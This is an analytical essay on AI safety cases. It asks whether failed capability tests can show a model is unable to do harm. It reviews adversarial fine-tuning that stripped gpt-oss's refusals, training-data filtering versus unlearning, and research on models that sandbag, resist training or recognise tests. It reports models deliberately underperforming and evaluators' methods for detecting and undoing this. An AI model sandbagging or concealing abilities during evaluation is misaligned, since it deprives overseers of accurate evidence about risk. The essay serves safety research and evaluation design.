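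Test scores don't settle it either. A model with a hidden ability and a model with none can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore measure how much useful information a model absorbs as it trains. Just before the model learns from each example, they record the probability *p* that it gave to the right answer. That answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. For *n* examples,

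excess description length = (total cost of the n answers) − n × L

where *L* is the trained model's average cost on new questions.

Two hypothetical crossword models are fine-tuned to choose between 16 possible answers to each clue. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 4 bits per clue, and both have reached 1 bit after 1,000 examples. One guesses for the first ten clues and then drops straight to 1 bit, so it has absorbed 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 2.5 bits over the 1,000 examples, so it has absorbed 1,000 × (2.5 − 1) = 1,500 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability before fine-tuning, since it needed only 30 bits.

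The measure is an imperfect test for hidden abilities. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so fast learning doesn't prove that a model already knew the rule. The measure's result also depends on the training method, and an attacker may have a better method than the testers.

There may be no sharp line between revealing an ability and adding one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match medical terms with their code numbers. Among the pairs the model already partly knew, it learned the better-known ones sooner, after about four to eight passes through the data. The model's knowledge of a fact before training therefore seems to be a matter of degree rather than something it either had or lacked.

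Even a clear distinction between revealing an ability and adding one would not be enough for a safety case, because an attacker can do both. A developer who tested only for hidden abilities would miss any that an attacker could easily teach the model.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to remove the model's refusals and to teach it dangerous skills. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

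The researchers trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and a mix of public, internal and synthetic datasets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's earlier o3 model by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

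The model's hacking scores barely changed. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. Supervised fine-tuning and other methods added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and using the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The study therefore mostly revealed abilities gpt-oss already had and added little to them.

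The failure to add much is harder to interpret, because the training sets were small and the scaffolding was simple. In addition, most of the training was reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts but doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues consider its failures weaker evidence of inability than those of supervised fine-tuning.

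Wallace and colleagues also skipped the obvious step of restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from the model's original training data, though they acknowledge that this might have helped an attacker. As an indirect reason to doubt it, they note that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. That may mean that extra biology data adds little, but it also suggests that halving the data hadn't removed much ability.

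OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either area. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not fully adopt a recommendation to publish clear criteria for "High". It told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can see the model's performance in tests (*c* in the earlier notation), but not the level it has to stay below (*t*).

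METR also pointed out that OpenAI's assumptions excluded an attacker who uses a model that someone else has retrained. A biology start-up could retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, and someone with almost no money could then download it. The attacker's own budget is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker can use.

Thinking Machines Lab relied on a narrower test when it released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of the model with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate latent ability. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Suppressing refusals can show what a model already knows, but it doesn't test which abilities an attacker could add by fine-tuning.

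### Models that never learned and models made to forget

Developers can also try to ensure that a model has no hidden ability for fine-tuning to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some models, they first removed training documents about biology that people could misuse. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% to 9% of all documents.

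They compared these models with models trained on all the data and then put through circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, one of several unlearning methods, is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

The researchers measured knowledge by proxy, using multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

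On these tests, the filtered models and the circuit-broken ones looked much alike, and both kept their general abilities. They came apart when the researchers tampered with them:

| What the researchers did | Filtered models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | The knowledge soon returned |
| Trained them on the missing subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
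| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Mostly failed |
| Trained them on the subject and supplied the passage | Answered well | Answered well |

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence here that revealing an ability differs from adding one. The text was not about the missing subject, so it can't have taught the models much about it. The circuit-broken models must have kept most of the knowledge in a form that ordinary training could uncover, while the filtered models had no such knowledge to uncover.

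A model could still use information missing from its training data if someone put it in the prompt. If our crossword company removed every crossword from its training data, a reader could paste in a guide to cryptic clues, and a good enough model might follow it. An inability claim has to allow for this because the model or its user could realistically have internet access. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model used this way may add little danger, since anyone who can find the passage can also read it. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for long technical material that a novice couldn't follow. Thinking Machines Lab also raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

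Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can only get precise facts from the few documents that contain them, whereas toxicity needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, this counts modestly against the behaviour view, because a method that removes abilities does not reliably remove tendencies.

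The resistance to retraining looks weaker when measured in money than in training steps. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computation if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to use it. The text could cost far more. Other researchers spent over $200,000 producing the test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

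Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. The effect was stronger in larger models, which were also harder to retrain. Even so, training the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance with $47 to $79 of computing time and at most about 0.4% as much data as the original training.

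### Whether the limit depends on the attacker

A limit on further training that ignored attackers, such as a fixed share of the original computation, would let a developer describe the model without guessing who might misuse it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires a new safety case after further training that uses over 10% of the original computation. But the protein models regained what they had lost with less than a twentieth of that, so somebody could undo the filtering without triggering a review.

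Another possible limit is the cost of building a comparable model from scratch. Anyone who can afford that has little need of the published weights, so it makes a natural upper limit, and Wallace and colleagues set theirs roughly there. It depends on the state of technology and not on any particular person, but it is too generous to be the only limit. It would treat a model that can be made dangerous for $80 the same as one that takes $5 million, though far more people can afford the first.

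The amount of information that a model has to absorb, which Donoway and colleagues measure in bits, comes closest to a property of the model itself. But 1,500 bits might be easy to supply for someone who already has the right examples and impossible for anyone else. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, too, the difficulty of an attack depends mainly on whether the attacker already has the data.

Whether training reveals an ability or adds one may therefore depend on the model, at least in clear cases, but how much training an inability claim has to account for depends on other people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers consider the full range of modified models others might make, including by merging models or training a new model on the original's outputs. A developer can do this without identifying a particular malicious actor, but it still has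 to estimate what people have and what they are likely to share.

### Engineered inability

The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, which treats filtering as a source of inability. Clymer and colleagues instead count filtering as a form of unlearning, which they class as control.

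Suppose one company buys a collection of text and deletes the crosswords, while another buys the same collection from a supplier who never included any. Both train on the same remaining text in the same way and end up with identical weights. If filtering is a control measure, the first company has a control argument and the second has an inability argument, even though their models are the same.

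If the argument is about what the model can do now, it seems not to matter whether the model never had an ability or had it removed. Two models with identical weights are equally likely to cause harm in any given setting and under any given elicitation method, however they were trained.

Counting past decisions as controls would also turn nearly every inability argument into a control argument. GPT-2 can't process audio because its developers built and trained it for text, but it would be odd to call that a safeguard. The control view would be correct, but only because "control" would include everything a developer ever did. Clymer and colleagues themselves define control measures more narrowly, as protocols and software that restrict how AI systems interact with the world. A model can't remember a crossword it never saw, even without such measures.

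However, developers rarely know that two models are identical. They know only that both fail the same tests, so each model's training history is useful. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken and filtered models had similar scores, but knowing that the circuit-broken model had been trained on the dangerous documents would have given testers a reason to look for remaining knowledge. The history is still only evidence for the claim, rather than part of it, and it becomes less useful as testing improves.

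A better defence of the control label is that the developer has to keep checking for relearned facts, as Clymer and colleagues describe. This safeguard stops working if the developer stops checking or loses the weights. On this reading, the label doesn't depend on how the model became ignorant. Either crossword company would have a control argument if it had to keep checking its model, and an inability argument if the model stayed incapable without further attention.

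Sorting models by history also becomes awkward when a developer combines prevention and removal. Maiwald and colleagues distinguish preventing an ability from removing it afterwards, and they count as prevention a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, which the developer then cuts out before release. The model did learn the knowledge, so sorting strictly by history would group it with models made to forget. If the developer keeps a complete copy for trusted users, it also needs a control argument for that copy.

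If we classify safety arguments by what they depend on now, filtering the training data does not guarantee an inability argument. When retraining costs $80 and the missing data is easy to get, the model is harmless only while somebody keeps the weights secure, which is a control. The claim that the model is harmless holds without that control if retraining would cost more than any realistic attacker could spend. The same weights could therefore support an inability argument one year and only a control argument a few years later, if computation becomes cheaper or somebody puts the missing data online.

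## Telling a model that cannot from a model that does not try

A failed test supports an inability argument only if the model was trying. If a crossword model openly declines 97 clues out of 100, evaluators can at least see that it didn't try them. A model that could solve all 100 clues but gives plausible wrong answers to 97 of them is harder to deal with. Its answers change with the clues, so it would pass Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for "trying", and its results would look just like those of a model that is bad at crosswords.

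Some models have sandbagged without being specially trained to do so. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the model would underperform on tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* adds that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. The finding therefore shows that GPT-5 may sandbag when it has a motive, but not how often it does so in ordinary tests.

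A model can underperform without a motive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could cause this by accident. Shallow unlearning might hide an ability instead of removing it, and training a model not to refuse might stop its open refusals but leave it quietly underperforming. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer might even deliberately train a model to do badly, since low scores on dangerous tasks are good for business.

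*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises this problem too, objecting that Google DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not sandbagging.

### How much a failed test is worth

Suppose the crossword company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is able to win the prize. A model without the ability always fails the company's test, and a model with the ability passes 95% of the time if it tries. Let *s* be the chance that a model with the ability sandbags. If the model fails the test, then

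P(able | failed) = f / (1 + f), where f = s + 0.05(1 − s)

Here *f* is the chance that an able model fails, either on purpose or by bad luck. If a sandbagging model sandbags every time, repeating the test removes the bad luck but leaves *s* unchanged:

| Chance that an able model sandbags (*s*) | Chance the model is able, after one failure | After very many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
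| 1% | 5.6% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If *s* is 100%, the developer learns nothing from the test. Even at 20%, running it thousands of times hardly helps, because a model that fails on purpose can keep failing. Calculations of how many trials are needed, such as 58,000 for a 5% risk, therefore assume that the model is trying in every trial. To justify that assumption, the developer needs other evidence that *s* is small.

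### Three answers to sandbagging

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to show that a model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One is to argue that it is incapable of sandbagging. To sandbag, a model has to work out that a high score would harm its goals and then act on that conclusion. If it cannot do this even when it is free to reason openly in its output, it presumably cannot sandbag. The developer then supports the claim that the model lacks a capability with a second inability claim, that it cannot sandbag.

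A developer can also monitor the model for signs that it intends to sandbag. This resembles a control argument, because the monitor has to be accurate and the model must not be able to subvert it. Balesni and colleagues thought the argument would be much harder to make if the model could disguise its reasoning, and impossible with the methods available in 2024 if the model could reason without writing anything down.

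Finally, a developer can try to *prevent* sandbagging by training the model on correct answers to very similar tasks. A model that has learned to do well on these should find it hard to fail at new tasks of the same type. The developer has to assume that the model cannot resist the training, and that the correct answers come from a source at least as capable as the model. The approach is also less certain for long tasks, because a model that takes many steps of its own may reach situations unlike any in the examples.

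Each of the three answers depends on the model being unable to do something, whether that is scheming, hiding its reasoning, or resisting training. The developer then has to establish that inability too, and a model might sandbag on the tests for it.

Balesni and colleagues point out in a footnote that a developer cannot assume a model is unable to sandbag when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can understand its own situation and plan around its overseers. It may lack these abilities, or it may have used them to fail on purpose. The developer can't rule out the second explanation by assuming that the model lacks the abilities, which would be circular because the test was supposed to show whether it has them.

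The crossword company can avoid the circularity because sandbagging does not require solving crosswords. It can test the model's strategic reasoning separately, and use monitoring or training to make that test reliable. Avoiding the circularity is harder for DeepMind, because its case was about stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a sandbagging model would use.

One way to tell whether a model is unable or not trying is to start with a model too weak to sandbag and test a series of slightly more capable ones. Balesni and colleagues suggest looking for a larger model whose scores on dangerous tasks unexpectedly fall or stop rising. This works only if the models are comparable and their abilities grow predictably. A model much more capable than the last might gain the ability to sandbag and to do harm in the same step.

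### Detecting underperformance

To check whether a detection method works, researchers need models they know are underperforming, so they train some. An early example, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), used models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden abilities. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that small random changes to an underperforming model's weights could raise its scores, although one would normally expect them to fall.

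Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set a harder problem. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train them. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

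| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, and weaker than its size suggested | 95% | 95% |

The blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one. It got one of the five right without training and two with it, although guessing would get two or three right on average. The rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence, but its mistakes also led it to recommend Cedar, after the first phase, as the only model fit to deploy.

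The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew really was a weaker model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of that size to do better. Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, correctly suggested that Cedar was being deceptive. But harmless behaviors in other models also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

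Psychologists have a different test for people who fake memory loss or other impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, while someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. A person who guesses at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 10 or fewer. The test failed on small language models that the researchers told to underperform, because these models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Even when the test works, a score at chance doesn't show that someone lacks the ability.

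OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that it would be hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it performed poorly on purpose or lacked the ability. The model's written reasoning may offer better evidence, but OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, including for sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence for this comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning than earlier models could, and cites similar results from the UK AI Security Institute.

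### Removing underperformance

A developer can try to remove underperformance without first detecting it. In the second phase of the game, the blue team trained Cedar repeatedly on a single correct answer from each test the team examined. This fully restored Cedar's performance, which is how the team identified it as underperforming. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

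The same training also improved some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which helped convince the blue team that it was sandbagging. Oak gained far more from training than the 13 points it gained when given its password, so the training must have done more than undo its underperformance. It is often hard to tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one.

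An inability argument depends more on stopping a model from holding back than on detecting whether it does. If the crossword model still solves only 3 clues in 100 after training that would have exposed any hidden ability, the company doesn't need to know whether the model was holding back before. If the training adds some ability by mistake, the company's estimate of the risk only becomes more cautious.

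But the training has to be on the tasks the model is sandbagging on. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on demonstrations of other tasks did not restore its performance on these, and neither did training it not to refuse. For some dangerous tasks, testers may not have a correct demonstration or may not want to write one.

The results may also be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and results from one blue team are not enough to estimate how often the methods fail.

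### Whether a model can resist training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a model cannot resist training. They trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain tasks when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. One version passed about 65% of coding checks without the sign and about 20% with it. They then rewarded correct answers through reinforcement learning to see whether the hidden ability would return.

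Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model avoids giving good answers. When the model had been thoroughly trained to underperform, its coding score hardly improved, while a less thoroughly trained version recovered much more. Another version became less accurate on biology questions when it saw the sign, even though it improved when the sign was absent.

Supervised fine-tuning was much more effective. On the biology questions, ten steps of training on correct examples raised accuracy from 80.0% to 98.0%. On the coding tasks, about 100 steps of training on a smaller model's better answers restored full performance. This suggests that a weaker model can supply the training examples if testers can recognise its successes.

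These results are a reason for caution about tests that rely mainly on reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Jang and colleagues based their biology experiment on that work. The results do not suggest that gpt-oss resisted its training, and the rise in its biology scores is some evidence that it didn't.

Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models that they had not trained to resist. When these models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. The researchers concluded that the models mainly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning, rather than the ability to reason that way. If so, the assumption that a model *cannot* resist training may be partly an assumption that it *does not* try to, which is a claim about its propensities.

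Examining a model's internals might eventually let evaluators measure its ability without its cooperation. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag in four different ways. Each model's early layers encoded whether to sandbag, and a later layer used that signal to determine the answer. Resetting the signal to its honest value at one layer in between restored the model's full ability.

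Tan and colleagues had installed the underperformance themselves, so, unlike testers of a new model, they knew what honest performance looked like. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probes behave differently from one model to another and don't transfer well between types of deception.

### Models that recognise tests

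A model that can tell a test from real use could underperform only in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each of the 12 models up to five questions about whether a record came from a test.

Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Elicitation matters here too, since using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

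Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could sandbag when asked whether it is being tested, so this measurement is circular too.

A model that recognises a test gives a misleading result only if recognising it changes how the model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether it does. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) made similar changes and found that they affected how often models took covert actions.

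Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes stated an intention to underperform on coding tasks and then wrote correct code anyway. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may help explain both results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites their finding and treats test awareness as a blind spot of any method that relies on behaviour.

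Some evaluators already limit their conclusions for this reason. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo did not consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of these rates and partly because it had only three days for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

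Both of those evaluations tested how a model tends to behave. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model trying to look well behaved has a reason to change its behaviour whenever it recognises a behavioural test, but recognising an ability test distorts the result only if the model also aims for a low score. For an inability argument, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the model would underperform if it expected a high score to count against it than whether it can recognise the test.

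*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a test designed for this question. Measuring sandbagging directly is difficult because testers may not know how well a model could do on a dangerous task. The researchers therefore gave a model harmless tasks and, in one condition, claimed that the tasks were part of a dangerous-capability test. They also gave the model a reason to avoid a high score. Since the tasks were the same, a lower score in that condition would reflect the model's willingness to underperform. The crossword company could run a similar test with easy general-knowledge questions to find out whether to trust the model's score on the clues.

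### Evidence for a claim and the content of the claim

A test of this kind measures a propensity, which trustworthiness arguments normally address. One could conclude that every inability claim now contains the trustworthiness premise that the model was honestly trying. Balesni and colleagues' formula for scheming separates the chance that a model can scheme from the chance that it will. But testers may have to rely on the model's willingness to show its abilities when they estimate the first chance.

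An inability claim covers every disposition in the set D from the first section, but in any one test the model has only one disposition. If the model is trying to solve as many clues as possible, the result is a fair guide to what it would do under a worse disposition. If it is hiding the ability, the test provides little evidence about the other dispositions, however many times the company repeats it.

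The reply is that a premise can be necessary as evidence for a conclusion without being part of that conclusion. Suppose an army doctor asks a conscript to read the bottom line of an eye chart, and the conscript says it is a blur. The doctor has to decide whether to believe someone who would rather go home. But whether the conscript can read the line is a question about eyesight, and the doctor could also answer it without relying on the conscript's honesty, by measuring how the eyes focus light.

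The inability claim can also be true when the premise that the model was trying is false, so the premise is not part of the claim. For example, a model might deliberately fail every clue it could solve and still be far too weak to win the prize. Conversely, a model might try its hardest in every test and turn out to be an excellent solver, which would make the premise true and the claim false.

An inability argument also requires less trust in the model than a trustworthiness argument, which depends on the model behaving well for as long as people use it. The inability argument requires only that the model tried during the tests, or that it could not prevent training from exposing what it could do. If the model became malicious the day after the tests, its earlier honest failures would still be evidence that it was too weak to cause the harm.

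So the reply is right that an inability claim is not a kind of trustworthiness claim, but this does not make the evidence any easier to get. If a developer has only low scores to support an inability claim, and no good reason to think that the model was trying, the claim is clear but there is very little evidence for it.

Some inability arguments do not need the premise. Nobody has to trust GPT-2 to conclude that it can't process audio, and a model that cannot reason strategically cannot sandbag for strategic reasons. A developer who can use supervised fine-tuning on good examples may be able to rely on that instead of on the model's honesty. The premise matters most for frontier models, which can recognise tests and reason about their consequences, and for dangerous tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

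Even when a model is weak, a company may have to trust whoever supplied it. Tan and colleagues studied small models that researchers had deliberately made underperform. If the crossword company bought its model from a supplier who had done the same, the model's lack of cunning would not be reassuring. The company would have to rely on the supplier's honesty, or train the model on enough solved clues to find out whether it could do better.

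## What the classification changes in a safety case

A company that buys a model has to decide how far to rely on the supplier's safety case. That depends on which kind of argument the case contains, and the case may be mislabeled.

### Relying on a supplier's safety case

Suppose the crossword company licenses its model to a puzzle magazine with its own prize. If the company showed that the model cannot solve crosswords, the magazine can use the same argument, provided its crosswords are no easier. If the company relied on the filter on the newspaper's website, the magazine has no protection until it installs a filter too. If the company showed that the model refuses to help cheats, the refusals will probably carry over, but only if the magazine doesn't retrain the model and its readers ask for help in much the same ways.

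Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company, RobotCorp, that would get Gemini 2.5 Pro without the Google oversight that DeepMind's safety case relied on. RobotCorp also wanted to rule out any death and any loss above $10 million, whereas DeepMind's reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. A model too weak to cause the larger harm might still cause the smaller one, so a sound inability argument in DeepMind's safety case would not automatically apply to RobotCorp.

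Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases, which treat the model as a part that customers will build into larger systems. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars, railways and industrial equipment already do this. A component case would state the conditions of use under which its claim holds and what customers must do to meet them. It would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, so that customers don't have to work this out themselves. It would include test results for a specified configuration of the model, in a form that helps customers decide how capable an opponent their own safeguards must withstand.

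Conditions of use can turn an inability argument into a control argument. If the crossword company writes "we tested the model with up to $10 of computation per attempt", it describes the limits of its evidence. If it writes "do not connect the model to a dictionary program", the claim holds only while the magazine follows that instruction and stops its readers from connecting one. The magazine then has a safeguard to maintain, even if the document is labelled an inability argument.

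Barrett and colleagues think a genuine inability case would be very useful to customers, but they expect that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. They know of no component case based on alignment, meaning one that argues the model's goals make it safe in any setting. Customers therefore have to build control cases themselves.

RobotCorp's attempt illustrates the work involved. The team planned physical limits on the robots that no code could override, and a review system that assumes the AI agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. They expected to drop DeepMind's inability argument from later versions of the safety case. Nobody had yet gathered evidence that the new controls would work, so the team asked whether to pay for more work on them instead of whether to deploy the agent.

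### What should reopen a finding

Even a customer with the right kind of argument needs to know when it expires. Inability and control findings expire for different reasons:

| Event | Inability finding | Control finding |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds better scaffolding | Reopen if the gain could exceed the margin | Reopen if it could help the model get past the safeguards |
| The model gains a tool, such as web access | Reopen unless the tests included it | Reopen unless the safeguards cover it |
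| More people get access | Reopen if they could make more attempts, or more skilful ones, than the tests allowed for | Reopen, because more people can look for weaknesses and monitors have more to check |
| Somebody fine-tunes the model | Reopen if the training goes beyond what testers tried | Reopen if it makes the model better at evading safeguards, or changes a trusted monitor |
| Computation gets cheaper, or missing training data appears online | Reopen if more people could now cause the harm | Reopen only if it helps them defeat the safeguards |
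| A safeguard fails | No effect | Reopen at once |
| Somebody steals the weights | No effect, if the argument covers what a thief could do | Reopen at once, because the safeguards don't cover the stolen copy |

An inability finding covers every realistic setting, but wider access changes which settings are realistic. In the earlier example, the company needed 58,000 failed trials to support a claim that the risk from 1,000 attempts was below 5%. If the model becomes popular and people make 100,000 attempts, the same trials are compatible with a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.

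The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has its own rules on when developers must reassess a model's risks. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to only a few developers of the most advanced models. It requires them to tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable.

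If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update its report. Other reasons for an update include further training, new tools, more computation when the model runs, a change in how people use it, a serious incident involving a similar model, and better evaluation methods. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an update at least every six months.

The six-month rule has an exception for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. This exception is risky for inability arguments because cheaper computation can undermine them even if the model stays the same. The developer would still have to update its report if it had reason to think its assessment was seriously inaccurate, but it would have to notice the problem first.

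RobotCorp's draft case is stricter. Its claim is valid for three months, and the evidence for its code review applies only to one combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company repeats its checks.

When a control argument fails, developers can often repair it by fixing a safeguard or adding another. But once they can no longer show that a model is too weak to cause the harm, they have to withdraw the model or rely on a different kind of argument.

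Anthropic changed its argument in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had shown that its earlier models could not substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. It therefore added classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and strengthened security against theft of the model's weights.

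Anthropic acted without proof that the model was dangerous, which is consistent with the rule that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The new security also fits the change of argument, since someone who stole the model could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic still ruled out the next level of danger for Opus 4, so it relied on control for one level of harm and on inability for a higher one.

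### How hard testers have to try

The EU Code also sets a standard for the tests behind an inability argument. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk that testers underestimate a model, or that the model deceives them by sandbagging. Elicitation can include fine-tuning, improving the prompts, and adjusting the computation, scaffolding and tools.

The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. Testers must also match the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model. Expected use includes products that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes known products built on similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model.

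OpenAI's own products already used the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the games had tested a dangerous ability, the rule about expected use would have prevented OpenAI from relying only on the lower score.

The Code is less specific about how capable the misusers are. Its rules on securing weights describe a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend, but its elicitation rules give no such figures for misusers. Two developers could therefore assume very different misusers in their tests and both believe they had complied.

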